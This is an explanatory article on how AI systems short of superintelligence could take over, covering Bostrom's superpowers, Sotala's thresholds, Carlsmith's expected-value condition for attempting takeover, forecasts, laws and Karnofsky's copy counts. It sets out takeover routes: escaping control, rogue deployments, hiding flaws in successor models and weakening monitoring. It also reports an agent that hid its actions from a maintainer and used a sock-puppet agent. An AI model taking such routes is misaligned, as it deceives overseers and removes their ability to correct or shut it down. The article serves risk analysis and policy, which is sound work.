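# AI Takeover Without Superintelligence: Mechanisms, Arguments and Fiction

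## What takeover without superintelligence means

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain power over human affairs that people cannot take back. In the best-known accounts, the AI is a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Takeover without superintelligence is the same outcome brought about by weaker systems. These systems might be about as capable as people, or better than people in some fields and worse in others. They would have to rely on existing computers, markets, companies and weapons, and on people who help them willingly or without knowing it.

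No such takeover has happened. The possibility matters because systems weaker than superintelligence come first. If they are enough for a takeover, the danger begins earlier than the classic accounts suggest and takes a different form.

### Agents, misalignment and catastrophe

Most of the systems in question are AI agents, which use tools such as a browser or a computer terminal to carry out many steps towards a goal. Besides suggesting a flight, as a chatbot can, an agent can book and pay for it and write to the hotel.

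An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. It does not have to hate people or be conscious. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales compares two goals that a stock-trading system might have. One is to advise on a particular trade within the next minute, and the other is to make as much money as possible, at any time and by any means. A system with the second, "broadly-scoped" goal could use almost any amount of money, computing power and influence, and has a reason to avoid being switched off. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini use the name "Problem of Power-Seeking" for the idea that, under certain assumptions, advanced AI systems would seek power in dangerous ways because power helps them reach their other goals. The assumptions are open to dispute, and Bales himself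 guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

Loss of control is broader than takeover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as advanced AI systems operating outside human control, with no clear path to regaining it. An agent that copies itself onto rented servers and evades every attempt to delete it would fit that definition, even if it did not govern anyone or anything.

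Two other terms describe how severe the harm is. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, the researcher Kaj Sotala (2018) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could seriously damage human well-being across the world and kill ten million people or more. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Bales (2025) cites two examples of such a loss from the philosopher Toby Ord, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship. A takeover could therefore be an existential catastrophe without killing anyone, if it made a bad future permanent. An AI attack that killed fifty million people before armies defeated it would be a catastrophe but not a takeover.

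### Three levels of ability

Narrow AI is software that performs a limited set of tasks and has no general ability to learn or plan. Chess engines are narrow, as is the program that gathers power in Daniel Suarez's novel *Daemon*. Roughly human-level AI could do most of the intellectual work that a competent person does at a computer. Many writers call a system this broad an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. A superintelligence would be far more capable than that.

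The agents of late 2026 do not fit neatly on this scale. After several years of fast progress, they surpass human experts at some tasks but remain unreliable at others that a careful assistant would get right. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* singles out Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, for its ability to attack computer systems, and recommends continuous monitoring in case such models come to power fully autonomous cyber agents. A system can also have odd weaknesses in a field where it is strong. Programs that play the board game Go at a superhuman level have lost to opponents that used specially designed strategies, and Bales remarks that seemingly superhuman systems can fail in ways no human would. Calling such a system "human-level" averages abilities that are too uneven for the average to be useful. Its ability to take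 over depends on whether it has the specific skills that bring power.

### Bostrom's superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard answer to that question in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He described six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a chapter summary from an online reading group on the book, summarizes them as follows.

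| Superpower | Use in a takeover |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own intelligence |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping control, winning support, steering what people do |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping control |
| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance or space transport |
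| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover |

An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI system that writes better attack code than any living hacker still lacks the hacking superpower if the world's security teams, with their own software, can together keep up with it. But a system need not start with all six superpowers, because one that was very good at AI research could build itself the social skills it lacked.

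Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. First, researchers build a "seed" AI that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. Second, the AI becomes the main contributor to its own improvement, and its intelligence increases extremely fast. Third, it prepares in secret by forming a long-term plan, pretending to be friendly and, if necessary, escaping. Fourth, it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing people to remove opposition. At that point it has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other assets large enough to achieve complete world domination.

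Critics have disputed the link between intelligence and power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out that brains grew a great deal during the long evolution before humans, with no comparable gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation to people with a human's relation to a mouse, and Davis asked what follows if an elephant and a mouse are the better comparison.

In the discussion under Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, one participant cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as real examples of a decisive strategic advantage, since a few hundred men had defeated millions each time. Others objected that the Spaniards brought diseases to which they were immune, took leaders hostage and gained large numbers of local allies who misjudged how they would fare afterwards. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI system would have allies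 too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI as strategic adviser to one of them. Together, the objection and the reply make the example more relevant to weaker AI, because the conquerors were no more intelligent than the people they conquered but had better weapons, luck and a great deal of local help.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was more doubtful in the same discussion. He started from an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He noted that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a firm that dominant was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with taking everyone else's.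 He accepted that a very fast jump in ability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the world. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. His argument is a serious problem for any story in which one roughly human-level system beats everyone else by itself, but less of a problem if there are many systems or if people have already put them in charge of something.

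### Sotala's lower threshold

Sotala thinks Bostrom's threshold is too high for judging risk. He argues that superintelligence matters because it is assumed to include whatever abilities a world takeover requires, so a system with only those abilities would be just as dangerous, however "dumb" it was in other areas. He calls these abilities crucial capabilities and names social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as candidates. According to the abstract of his book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, on which his summary is based, they could emerge anywhere on the path from near-term narrow AI to full superintelligence.

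How much of a crucial capability an AI needs depends on its surroundings. The same skill at designing pathogens is a greater threat when the world has poor defences against disease. Position also matters, since anyone with the authority to launch a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with only ordinary human intelligence.

Sotala therefore adds a second threshold, the major strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society but not to dominate it. An AI system might act with only this advantage because waiting is also dangerous. If two systems could each achieve world domination given enough time to prepare, then the longer one waits, the more likely the other is to act first. Each therefore has an incentive to act when its chances are best, even if they are slim. In a scenario Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many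 poorly aligned prototypes reason this way, and society suffers catastrophic damage before it contains them. The turmoil could then weaken institutions and make the next failure worse.

AI systems with a major strategic advantage can cause a catastrophe, but if people then contain them, people win. A takeover also requires lasting power. In Sotala's scenarios, that power need not come from a decisive advantage. He assigns only a major advantage to "the gradual takeover", in which companies, governments and individuals turn over one function after another to AI systems until they depend on those systems.

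### Seizure and handover

An AI takeover can happen in two ways. In a seizure, AI systems take power against human wishes, by stealth, fraud or violence. In a handover, people give AI systems power, for reasons that look sensible at each step, until people can no longer take it back.

Sotala lists reasons why people might set an AI system free: profit or competitive pressure, crime or terrorism, ethical conviction, confidence that the system is safe, and desperation, such as that of someone close to death. Formal release may not be necessary. He imagines an AI that only advises a corporation, but its advice has never been wrong, so nobody will risk their job by rejecting it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also warns that loss of control could result if people deliberately release highly autonomous agents. Researchers use the term "gradual disempowerment"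 for a loss of control that happens through the economy, culture and government, with no single seizure of power.

The distinction matters when choosing safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment written for governments, recommends "defence-in-depth", which means using several independent layers of safeguards so that one can fail without disaster. It adds that these layers mainly address accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less against systemic risks. A handover is close to a systemic risk. Monitoring that can catch an agent stealing a password would find no violation if a board of directors had voted to give the agent that password.

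### What Bales counts as a takeover

Bales reserves the word "takeover" for the first route, in which AI systems disempower humanity by seizing power. He excludes cases where the world has grown too complex for people to steer, though he considers this a real form of disempowerment. The broader definition at the start of this section includes a handover if people can no longer reverse it. His analysis is still the most careful account of what "power" means in these arguments.

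He distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from power-over, the ability to make others do what they would otherwise not do. The case for expecting AI to seek power concerns power-to, since money and technology help with most goals. But one party can gain power-to without loss to anyone else. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, grows rich, and patients gain as well. It therefore does not follow that humans lose power whenever AI gains it. The argument must also show that AI systems would either come to rule people or take resources that people need.

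Bales then describes three ways in which people could lose out.

- Domination is illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach who directs a team with its consent and for its benefit does not dominate it. An AI system that directed people purely for its own ends plausibly would.
- Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build good lives, through lack of food, shelter, social ties or freedom to act.
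- Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Disenfranchisement and incapacitation can occur separately. If AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy and left Earth to humans, humanity would be largely disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Disenfranchisement is closest to what most writers fear from a takeover, and Bales thinks it is likely only if some AI systems have broadly scoped goals.

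Bales argues that AI has a motive to control people only if they are useful or threatening to it. Very weak systems could not gain such control, and very strong ones would not need human labour and would have little to fear from human anger. Bales calls the range between them the Goldilocks zone. Roughly human-level AI is the obvious candidate for this zone, because it has no bodies of its own and people can unplug its servers. But Bales warns that the zone may be empty, because any system able to control people might also be able to do without them.

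Force may be a poor choice for an AI system. People would retaliate, using whatever AI systems they still controlled, and might form alliances with some systems against others. Nations often find trade cheaper and safer than war, and an AI system might reach the same conclusion. It could still gain a hold over people through economic pressure and manipulation, but the argument for disempowerment would then have more steps to prove. Bales concludes that the arguments for radical disempowerment rest on speculative claims and that scepticism is the right response until there is strong evidence. This conclusion applies to AI systems seizing power and doesn't address the possibility that people hand it over.

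### The boundary with coups

People could also use obedient AI to seize power. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of a report on that danger, points out that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders. AI could remove this check in three ways. Leaders could replace staff with systems loyal to them alone. They could build hidden loyalties into systems that others then adopt. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems for their own use.

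When a person uses AI to seize power, the machinery is nearly the same as in an AI takeover, and many of the precautions overlap, such as auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties and monitoring what they do. The two cases differ in who holds power at the end. If a general rules through machines that would step down on command, people have lost their freedom to the general.

The line between an AI takeover and a human coup that uses AI blurs in practice. In one case raised in the discussion of the report, AI systems are almost certain to prevail eventually but keep a human leader for now because it is convenient, and he believes he is in charge. If the test is whether people can take power back, this is already an AI takeover once the leader can no longer dismiss the systems. A human coup could also make a later AI takeover easier. Its leader would have to trust the AI, since most people would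 oppose the plan and he could not easily enlist them to check on the AI.

### What a takeover would need

A superintelligence could, by assumption, invent whatever it lacked. Weaker systems would have to get five things from the world as it is.

- Many capable workers. A single human-level agent is about as dangerous as one clever criminal. Thousands or millions of copies working together would be closer to a large company or an army staff.
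- Computers. Every copy needs chips and electricity, somewhere people will not switch it off. A set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission is a rogue deployment.
- Money, to rent the computers, buy goods and pay people.
- Human help. Software without bodies needs people to sign leases, carry parcels and repair machines. Human compliance covers everyone who does what an AI system needs, whether for pay, from persuasion, fear or habit, or without knowing whom they serve.
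- Dependence or force. Something must stop people from reversing the result. Either they rely on the systems so heavily that shutting them down would cost too much, or the systems hold hard power, the ability to compel others through armies, police and weapons.

AI systems attempting a seizure would have to obtain the first four in secret or against resistance, and obtaining any one of the four could expose the attempt. In a handover, companies and governments supply all four openly as part of ordinary business, and only the last still has to develop.

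## How seriously risk analysts take the possibility

Governments and AI companies now treat loss of control as a risk that could come from systems well short of superintelligence. But in 2026 the most prominent warnings of an outright takeover still involve AI far more capable than people, and for years researchers gave little attention to takeover by weaker systems.

### The discussion of 2013

In 2013 Daniel Suarez gave a TED talk on "lethal autonomy", the ability of a robot to kill without a human making the decision. A member of LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early debate about AI risk, started a thread about it. The member had searched the forum for "Daemon" and "checks and balances" and found no group discussion of the subject. No organisation seemed to be working to prevent political disasters from near-term AI, not even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute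 (MIRI), which studied the dangers of superintelligence.

One commenter objected to calling this "AI risk" because the term meant risk from smarter-than-human AI. The commenter thought the drones were dangerous because people had given them too much power, but granted that even a dumb AI could be dangerous if someone connected it to nuclear warheads. Another participant thought it mattered little whether an AI got its power by outsmarting people or because someone handed it a gun. The thread also included the suggestion that anyone who wanted to save the world from hostile superintelligence might do best to spend all their time on that.

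One search of one forum is weak evidence of neglect. The thread's author was also mainly worried about tyrants with obedient drones, which is closer to an AI-enabled coup than to an AI takeover. Still, the commenter's definition was the usual one, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reinforced it a year later. It was reasonable to leave weaker AI aside on the assumptions that people could defeat an AI no smarter than they were, and that such an AI would soon build a stronger one or be replaced by one.

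### Whether people could defeat a weaker AI

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reads the classic arguments of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, as relying heavily on the premise that some AI systems will be able to take over very easily, by many different methods and with a very high chance of success. The AI's exact motives, which hardly matter if this premise is true, matter a great deal if it is false.

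Carlsmith sets out three conditions for an AI to rationally attempt a takeover. It must be able to make plans and carry them out. Its goals must reach far enough ahead for a takeover to help achieve them, as Bales's broadly scoped goals do. Finally, its incentives must favour a takeover over the best peaceful option.

A simple formula captures much of the reasoning about incentives. Let S be the value that the AI places on a successful takeover, F the value of a failed one, B the value of its best peaceful option, and p its chance of success. An AI that maximises expected value will attempt a takeover only if

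pS + (1 − p)F > B, or equivalently p > (B − F) / (S − F).

Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI, failure 0 and cooperation 90. The AI should then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. When success is almost certain, even a tiny gain justifies the attempt. Bostrom can therefore imagine an AI that wants to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to keep checking that it has done so.

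An AI with even odds would cooperate in this example. People could give it stronger reasons to cooperate by making cooperation more rewarding or failure worse for it. They could also strengthen its inhibitions, which the formula leaves out. An AI with a vast range of routes to power can probably find one that its training never taught it to avoid. If an AI's only routes involve hacking data centres and lying to people, a fairly crude aversion to both might be enough to stop it.

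This is reassuring about weaker AI only if the system judges its chances well and has something to lose. An AI that expects its developers to delete or retrain it may value cooperation at 10 instead of 90, and would then attempt a takeover at any chance of success above 10 per cent. Sotala's "wars of the desperate AIs" start from a similar calculation.

Real agents also take risks for much smaller gains than control of the world. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports an example that Paul Christiano gave an audience in Toronto, from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code online to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer got in the way, it hid what it had done and set up a second agent, posing as a user, to vouch for the request. Nothing in the account suggests that the agent was trying to rule anyone. But Carlsmith notes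 that a takeover could begin with systems seeking only somewhat more freedom, more resources or better odds of survival.

The assumption that people would win is most convincing for a single AI acting alone. Carlsmith is more optimistic about preventing one AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage than about preventing many AIs with different values from coordinating to take over. Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI risk, argues that human-level systems could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. The assumption also does not apply to a handover, which involves no fight.

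A reader of Carlsmith's essay argued more broadly that people already live among powerful agents who do not share their values, and that violent takeovers are far rarer than one would expect if differing values were enough to cause them. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because no human rival can make a million copies of himself, and people still staff the courts and police forces that restrain ambitious individuals. The same reader would not much mind if AI systems lawfully came to own nearly everything, but that is a view about whether the outcome would be bad and does not make it less likely.

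### The short-stage argument

The other reason for neglect is that human-level AI may not stay human-level for long. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) give MIRI's version of this argument, which is that AI progress does not stop at human ability and that systems with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence. Their main example is the board game Go, where AI went in one year from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

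Go is an unusually favourable case, because a program can play itself millions of times and the winner is always clear. An AI can't practise running a company or winning over a general in this way. But the argument only requires AI to become good at AI research, where many results are easy to check, and not to improve at everything equally fast.

LessWrong commenter Mitchell_Porter argues that any agentic AI short of superintelligence will tend to give rise to one, because superintelligence would empower the agent. He adds that the agent must be able to make the superintelligence serve its own purposes. The weaker AI would therefore face the same alignment problem that people face now. A misaligned AI that could not solve it would have a reason to delay its own replacement and seek power with the abilities it already had.

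### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon used by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's largely software-based tasks, horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. If that continued, they would reach nearly seven working weeks by November 2027.

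The trend is more robust than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

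Models do worse when a task calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, he finds that the extrapolated horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

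Time horizons are an imperfect measure of a model's ability to take over because nobody tries to stop the model from completing a METR task. A system that can do a month of programming might still fail at a month of fraud while investigators are looking for it. But it would not need a reliable month-long plan if thousands of copies could each make an attempt and only a few had to succeed.

Evidence on AI research is more directly relevant to how long the human-level stage will last. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could accelerate other developers.

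That assessment prompted the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to shorten its timelines sharply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses two milestones. A company has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" beats the best human experts at virtually all tasks. Before the update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, had given only even odds of reaching the first milestone before 2029. In November 2026, all the authors expected the first milestone in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and put the chance of reaching the second before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

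Others read the same evidence more cautiously.

- Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly lead to superintelligence, but puts the chance of getting one in 2027 at somewhat under half.
- Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks full automation of AI research is closer than he had believed. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because experiments need computing power, and a shortage of it could hold back even an unlimited supply of AI researchers. Without that acceleration, he still expects automation to make progress two to three times faster.
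- Ege Erdil, in a conversation that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo's figure is above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

These forecasts imply very different lengths for the human-level stage. In the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year. Early in 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the transition would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. If Erdil is right, highly capable but incomplete systems could be the strongest available for more than a decade.

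### What a short stage would and would not mean

If the human-level stage is short, human-level AI has less time to take over. This most reduces the likelihood of routes that depend on slow human institutions. Armies take years to buy equipment, and a government is unlikely to become helplessly dependent on AI in eighteen months. If superintelligence arrives by 2029, a gradual handover to weaker systems will probably be incomplete, although people may have given up enough control by then to make a takeover by superintelligence harder to resist.

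Takeover routes that begin inside an AI company depend much less on superintelligence. The company already has the computers, the models and staff who trust the models' output. A misaligned system that does much of the company's research could shape its successor's training, hide a flaw in the successor or weaken monitoring, even if it couldn't defeat an army. Superintelligence would later provide the strength to take over, but people might have lost control before then. The result could accurately be called a takeover by superintelligence, but that description would be misleading about when people could still have prevented it.

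Carlsmith gives a more hopeful reason to care about this period. Weaker AI systems could help people study alignment, secure computers and strengthen other defences before more capable systems arrive. It therefore matters what goals the weaker systems have, and whether they would gain more from helping than from sabotage.

Policy could also lengthen the stage. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or substantially slow development at the frontier. If they succeeded, the strongest systems might remain near human level for years, and would spread through companies and governments during that time. That would make the dangers of superintelligence more distant but give those of weaker AI longer to develop. The argument that the stage will be short is therefore weakest if development is slowed, which is what many of the people most worried about superintelligence are trying to achieve.

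### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano gave the most widely reported warning of 2026. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and recently joined OpenAI's board. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the opening of his lectures in Toronto in November, where he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control Earth, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. If development continues as fast as possible, he puts the risk at "something like a coin flip".

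In an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the risk of takeover over the next year at closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. His definition doesn't specify how intelligent the systems must be, but the danger he describes comes from systems "much better than humans at almost everything". His main short-term worry, in the passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, is that AI will automate its own development and so improve very quickly.

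In the scenario that Häggström (2026) summarises in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, a swarm of agents inside an AI company gains effective control of the company and copies itself out. Billions of superhumanly capable copies then take over internet-based infrastructure and overthrow the US government. Overthrowing the government would require far more than the early steps, which resemble incidents that have already happened with weaker systems. For example, OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, as Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recall in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

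Headlines overstate how much his position has changed. In 2014 he made an exception for a very fast jump in AI ability, and he now thinks such a jump may be close. His estimates are therefore evidence that an experienced researcher takes takeover seriously, but only indirect evidence about takeover by roughly human-level AI. In a 2019 essay, he described a scenario closer to that case, in which people lose influence without a sudden jump.

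### What surveys of experts show

Few expert surveys distinguish takeover by superintelligence from other AI catastrophes. The most useful is *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), by Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett. They contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide the probability among several explanations. One was a single hostile superintelligence of the kind Bostrom described. Two came from Christiano's 2019 essay and involved many systems. The others were war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse, and anything else.

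As a group, the respondents gave the scenarios broadly similar probabilities, although individuals disagreed considerably and most were very unsure of their own estimates. These specialists therefore saw a single superintelligence as only one of several serious possibilities. But the survey is old, and its respondents had chosen to work on these risks. Its categories also do not exactly match the distinction between human-level AI and superintelligence, and a war made worse by AI, for example, need not leave any AI in charge.

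Katja Grace and colleagues conducted a later and much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, not just safety specialists. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Another group of respondents was asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10 per cent. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the answers evidently depend on the wording, and neither number should be treated as precise.

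More than half of the respondents also thought that misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality warranted substantial or extreme concern. These scenarios do not need superintelligence, but they are mostly about what people do with AI. The survey therefore shows that many researchers are concerned about weaker AI, but not that they expect it to take over.

### People who reject the question

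Some critics doubt that any AI takeover deserves this much attention. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, treats AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. This is a serious objection to the handover route, which requires companies and governments to entrust AI with important work. It is weaker against a seizure that starts inside an AI company, where adoption has been fast.

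Other writers accept the danger of AI takeover but think weaker AI is the wrong focus. Bensinger and colleagues expect that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would cause human extinction, which leaves little reason to spend time on lesser systems. By contrast, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) cites an earlier argument that resources should go to the risks of "savant software", narrow but very able programs, before the hypothetical risks of superintelligence.

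### Laws and company safety frameworks

Official documents largely no longer treat superintelligence as a precondition for losing control of AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, like the Singapore Consensus, defines loss of control by its result, not by how intelligent the system is. In February 2026, the report judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. It was written before the incidents of that summer, in which agents temporarily escaped their developers' control.

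The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, it covers four systemic risks: cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Loss of control here means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This could happen with a model that is worse than a competent adult at many things.

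California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets a still lower bar for harm. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents, and the largest must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The legislature defined such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Qualifying causes include a model evading the control of its developer or user. Such an incident would be far smaller than a takeover, but developers would have to plan for it whether or not their model was superintelligent.

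The companies' own frameworks set their warning thresholds near the level of a skilled employee. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement at the equivalent of giving each OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework includes models whose reasoning and stealth could let them undermine human control. The companies chose such thresholds partly because weaker systems can lead to stronger ones. The frameworks therefore show that the companies think precautions must begin before superintelligence, but not that they expect human-level AI to take over.

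METR has tried to assess the danger across the whole industry. In its *Progress Report* (2025), it set out to produce the first comprehensive assessments of the near-term risk from losing control of frontier systems. It has since published a Frontier Risk Report.

Most of this work is about sudden loss of control. Chin treats sudden and gradual loss as separate catastrophic risks, and notes that leading companies' capability tests typically cover sudden loss. He includes gradual loss among the threats that analysts increasingly find credible, but it is harder to test for. A company can measure whether its model is able to evade monitoring, but it can't learn from the model alone how many banks, ministries and armies will come to depend on it.

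## Whether large numbers could replace superior intelligence

A company that has trained one human-level AI system can run a great many copies of it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky used this fact to argue that AI systems could take over without being superintelligent. He argued that systems with ordinary human skills could come to outnumber people and control more resources. By "defeat" he meant that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

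### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky sets aside the question of why AI systems would attack. He asks readers to suppose that people, for some strange reason, keep building human-level systems that work together to overthrow humanity. His argument has five steps.

1. Training an AI takes far more computation than running one copy, much as developing Windows cost Microsoft far more than running it costs a user.
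2. The developer therefore finishes training with enough computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year.
3. The copies can do the work of highly paid people such as scientists, software engineers and financial traders. Their earnings buy more hardware, and their research lets the same hardware run more copies, so their number could reach billions.
4. A population of that size could have an economy at least as large as the human one.
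5. Once the systems have some servers that people cannot shut down, they could gather enough weapons and human allies to overpower everyone else.

Karnofsky compares the copies to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who want to bring down civilisation and can reach Earth only through the internet. He thinks people would be right to worry about such a population. He does not think keeping the number of copies small would remove the danger, because a single escaped system could use the world's remaining hardware to multiply.

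### The arithmetic

The number of copies follows from a simple formula:

copies = training computation ÷ (computation per copy per second × seconds run).

Karnofsky bases his figures on a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036. Training takes 10³⁰ operations, and each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so

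10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁸.

That is about 320 million copies running for a year. Karnofsky counts roughly 5 billion people of working age, so the copies would equal about 6 per cent of that number, near the bottom of his range of 5 to 10 per cent. They would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than a hundred to one.

The formula gives a total amount of work, which the developer could use up faster or slower. If training had taken four months instead of a year, the hardware used for it could run nearly a billion copies at once.

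The result also depends directly on the size of the training run. One critic of the essay calculated that 10³⁰ operations would have cost about 10 trillion dollars at 2021 prices, or a tenth of the world's yearly output. At 10²⁶ operations, the level at which California's SB 53 begins to apply, the formula gives only about 32,000 copies, the size of one large company's workforce.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

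A developer can run copies of its model on the hardware that serves its customers, as well as on the chips that trained it. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates how much human work OpenAI's hardware could have done in autumn 2025. It puts that hardware at the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 10²⁵ operations a day. Using Karnofsky's figure for the computation one copy needs, this would support about 1.2 million copies running around the clock.

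Epoch AI replaced that computing requirement with figures for a real model, GPT-5. AI models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and GPT-5 needed an estimated 100 to 600 billion operations per token. Epoch AI used this range and data on ChatGPT's use to estimate that GPT-5 could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day.

Deciding how many tokens equal a day of human work is hard. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would make GPT-5 equal to 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. By that standard, it was equal to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

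Hardware has grown quickly since then. Li and Bye (2026) calculate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips built from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. They base this on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, whose supply limits how many AI chips companies can make. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the upper bound for cheap models as nearly 2 billion, or 40 per cent of Karnofsky's figure for the working-age population.

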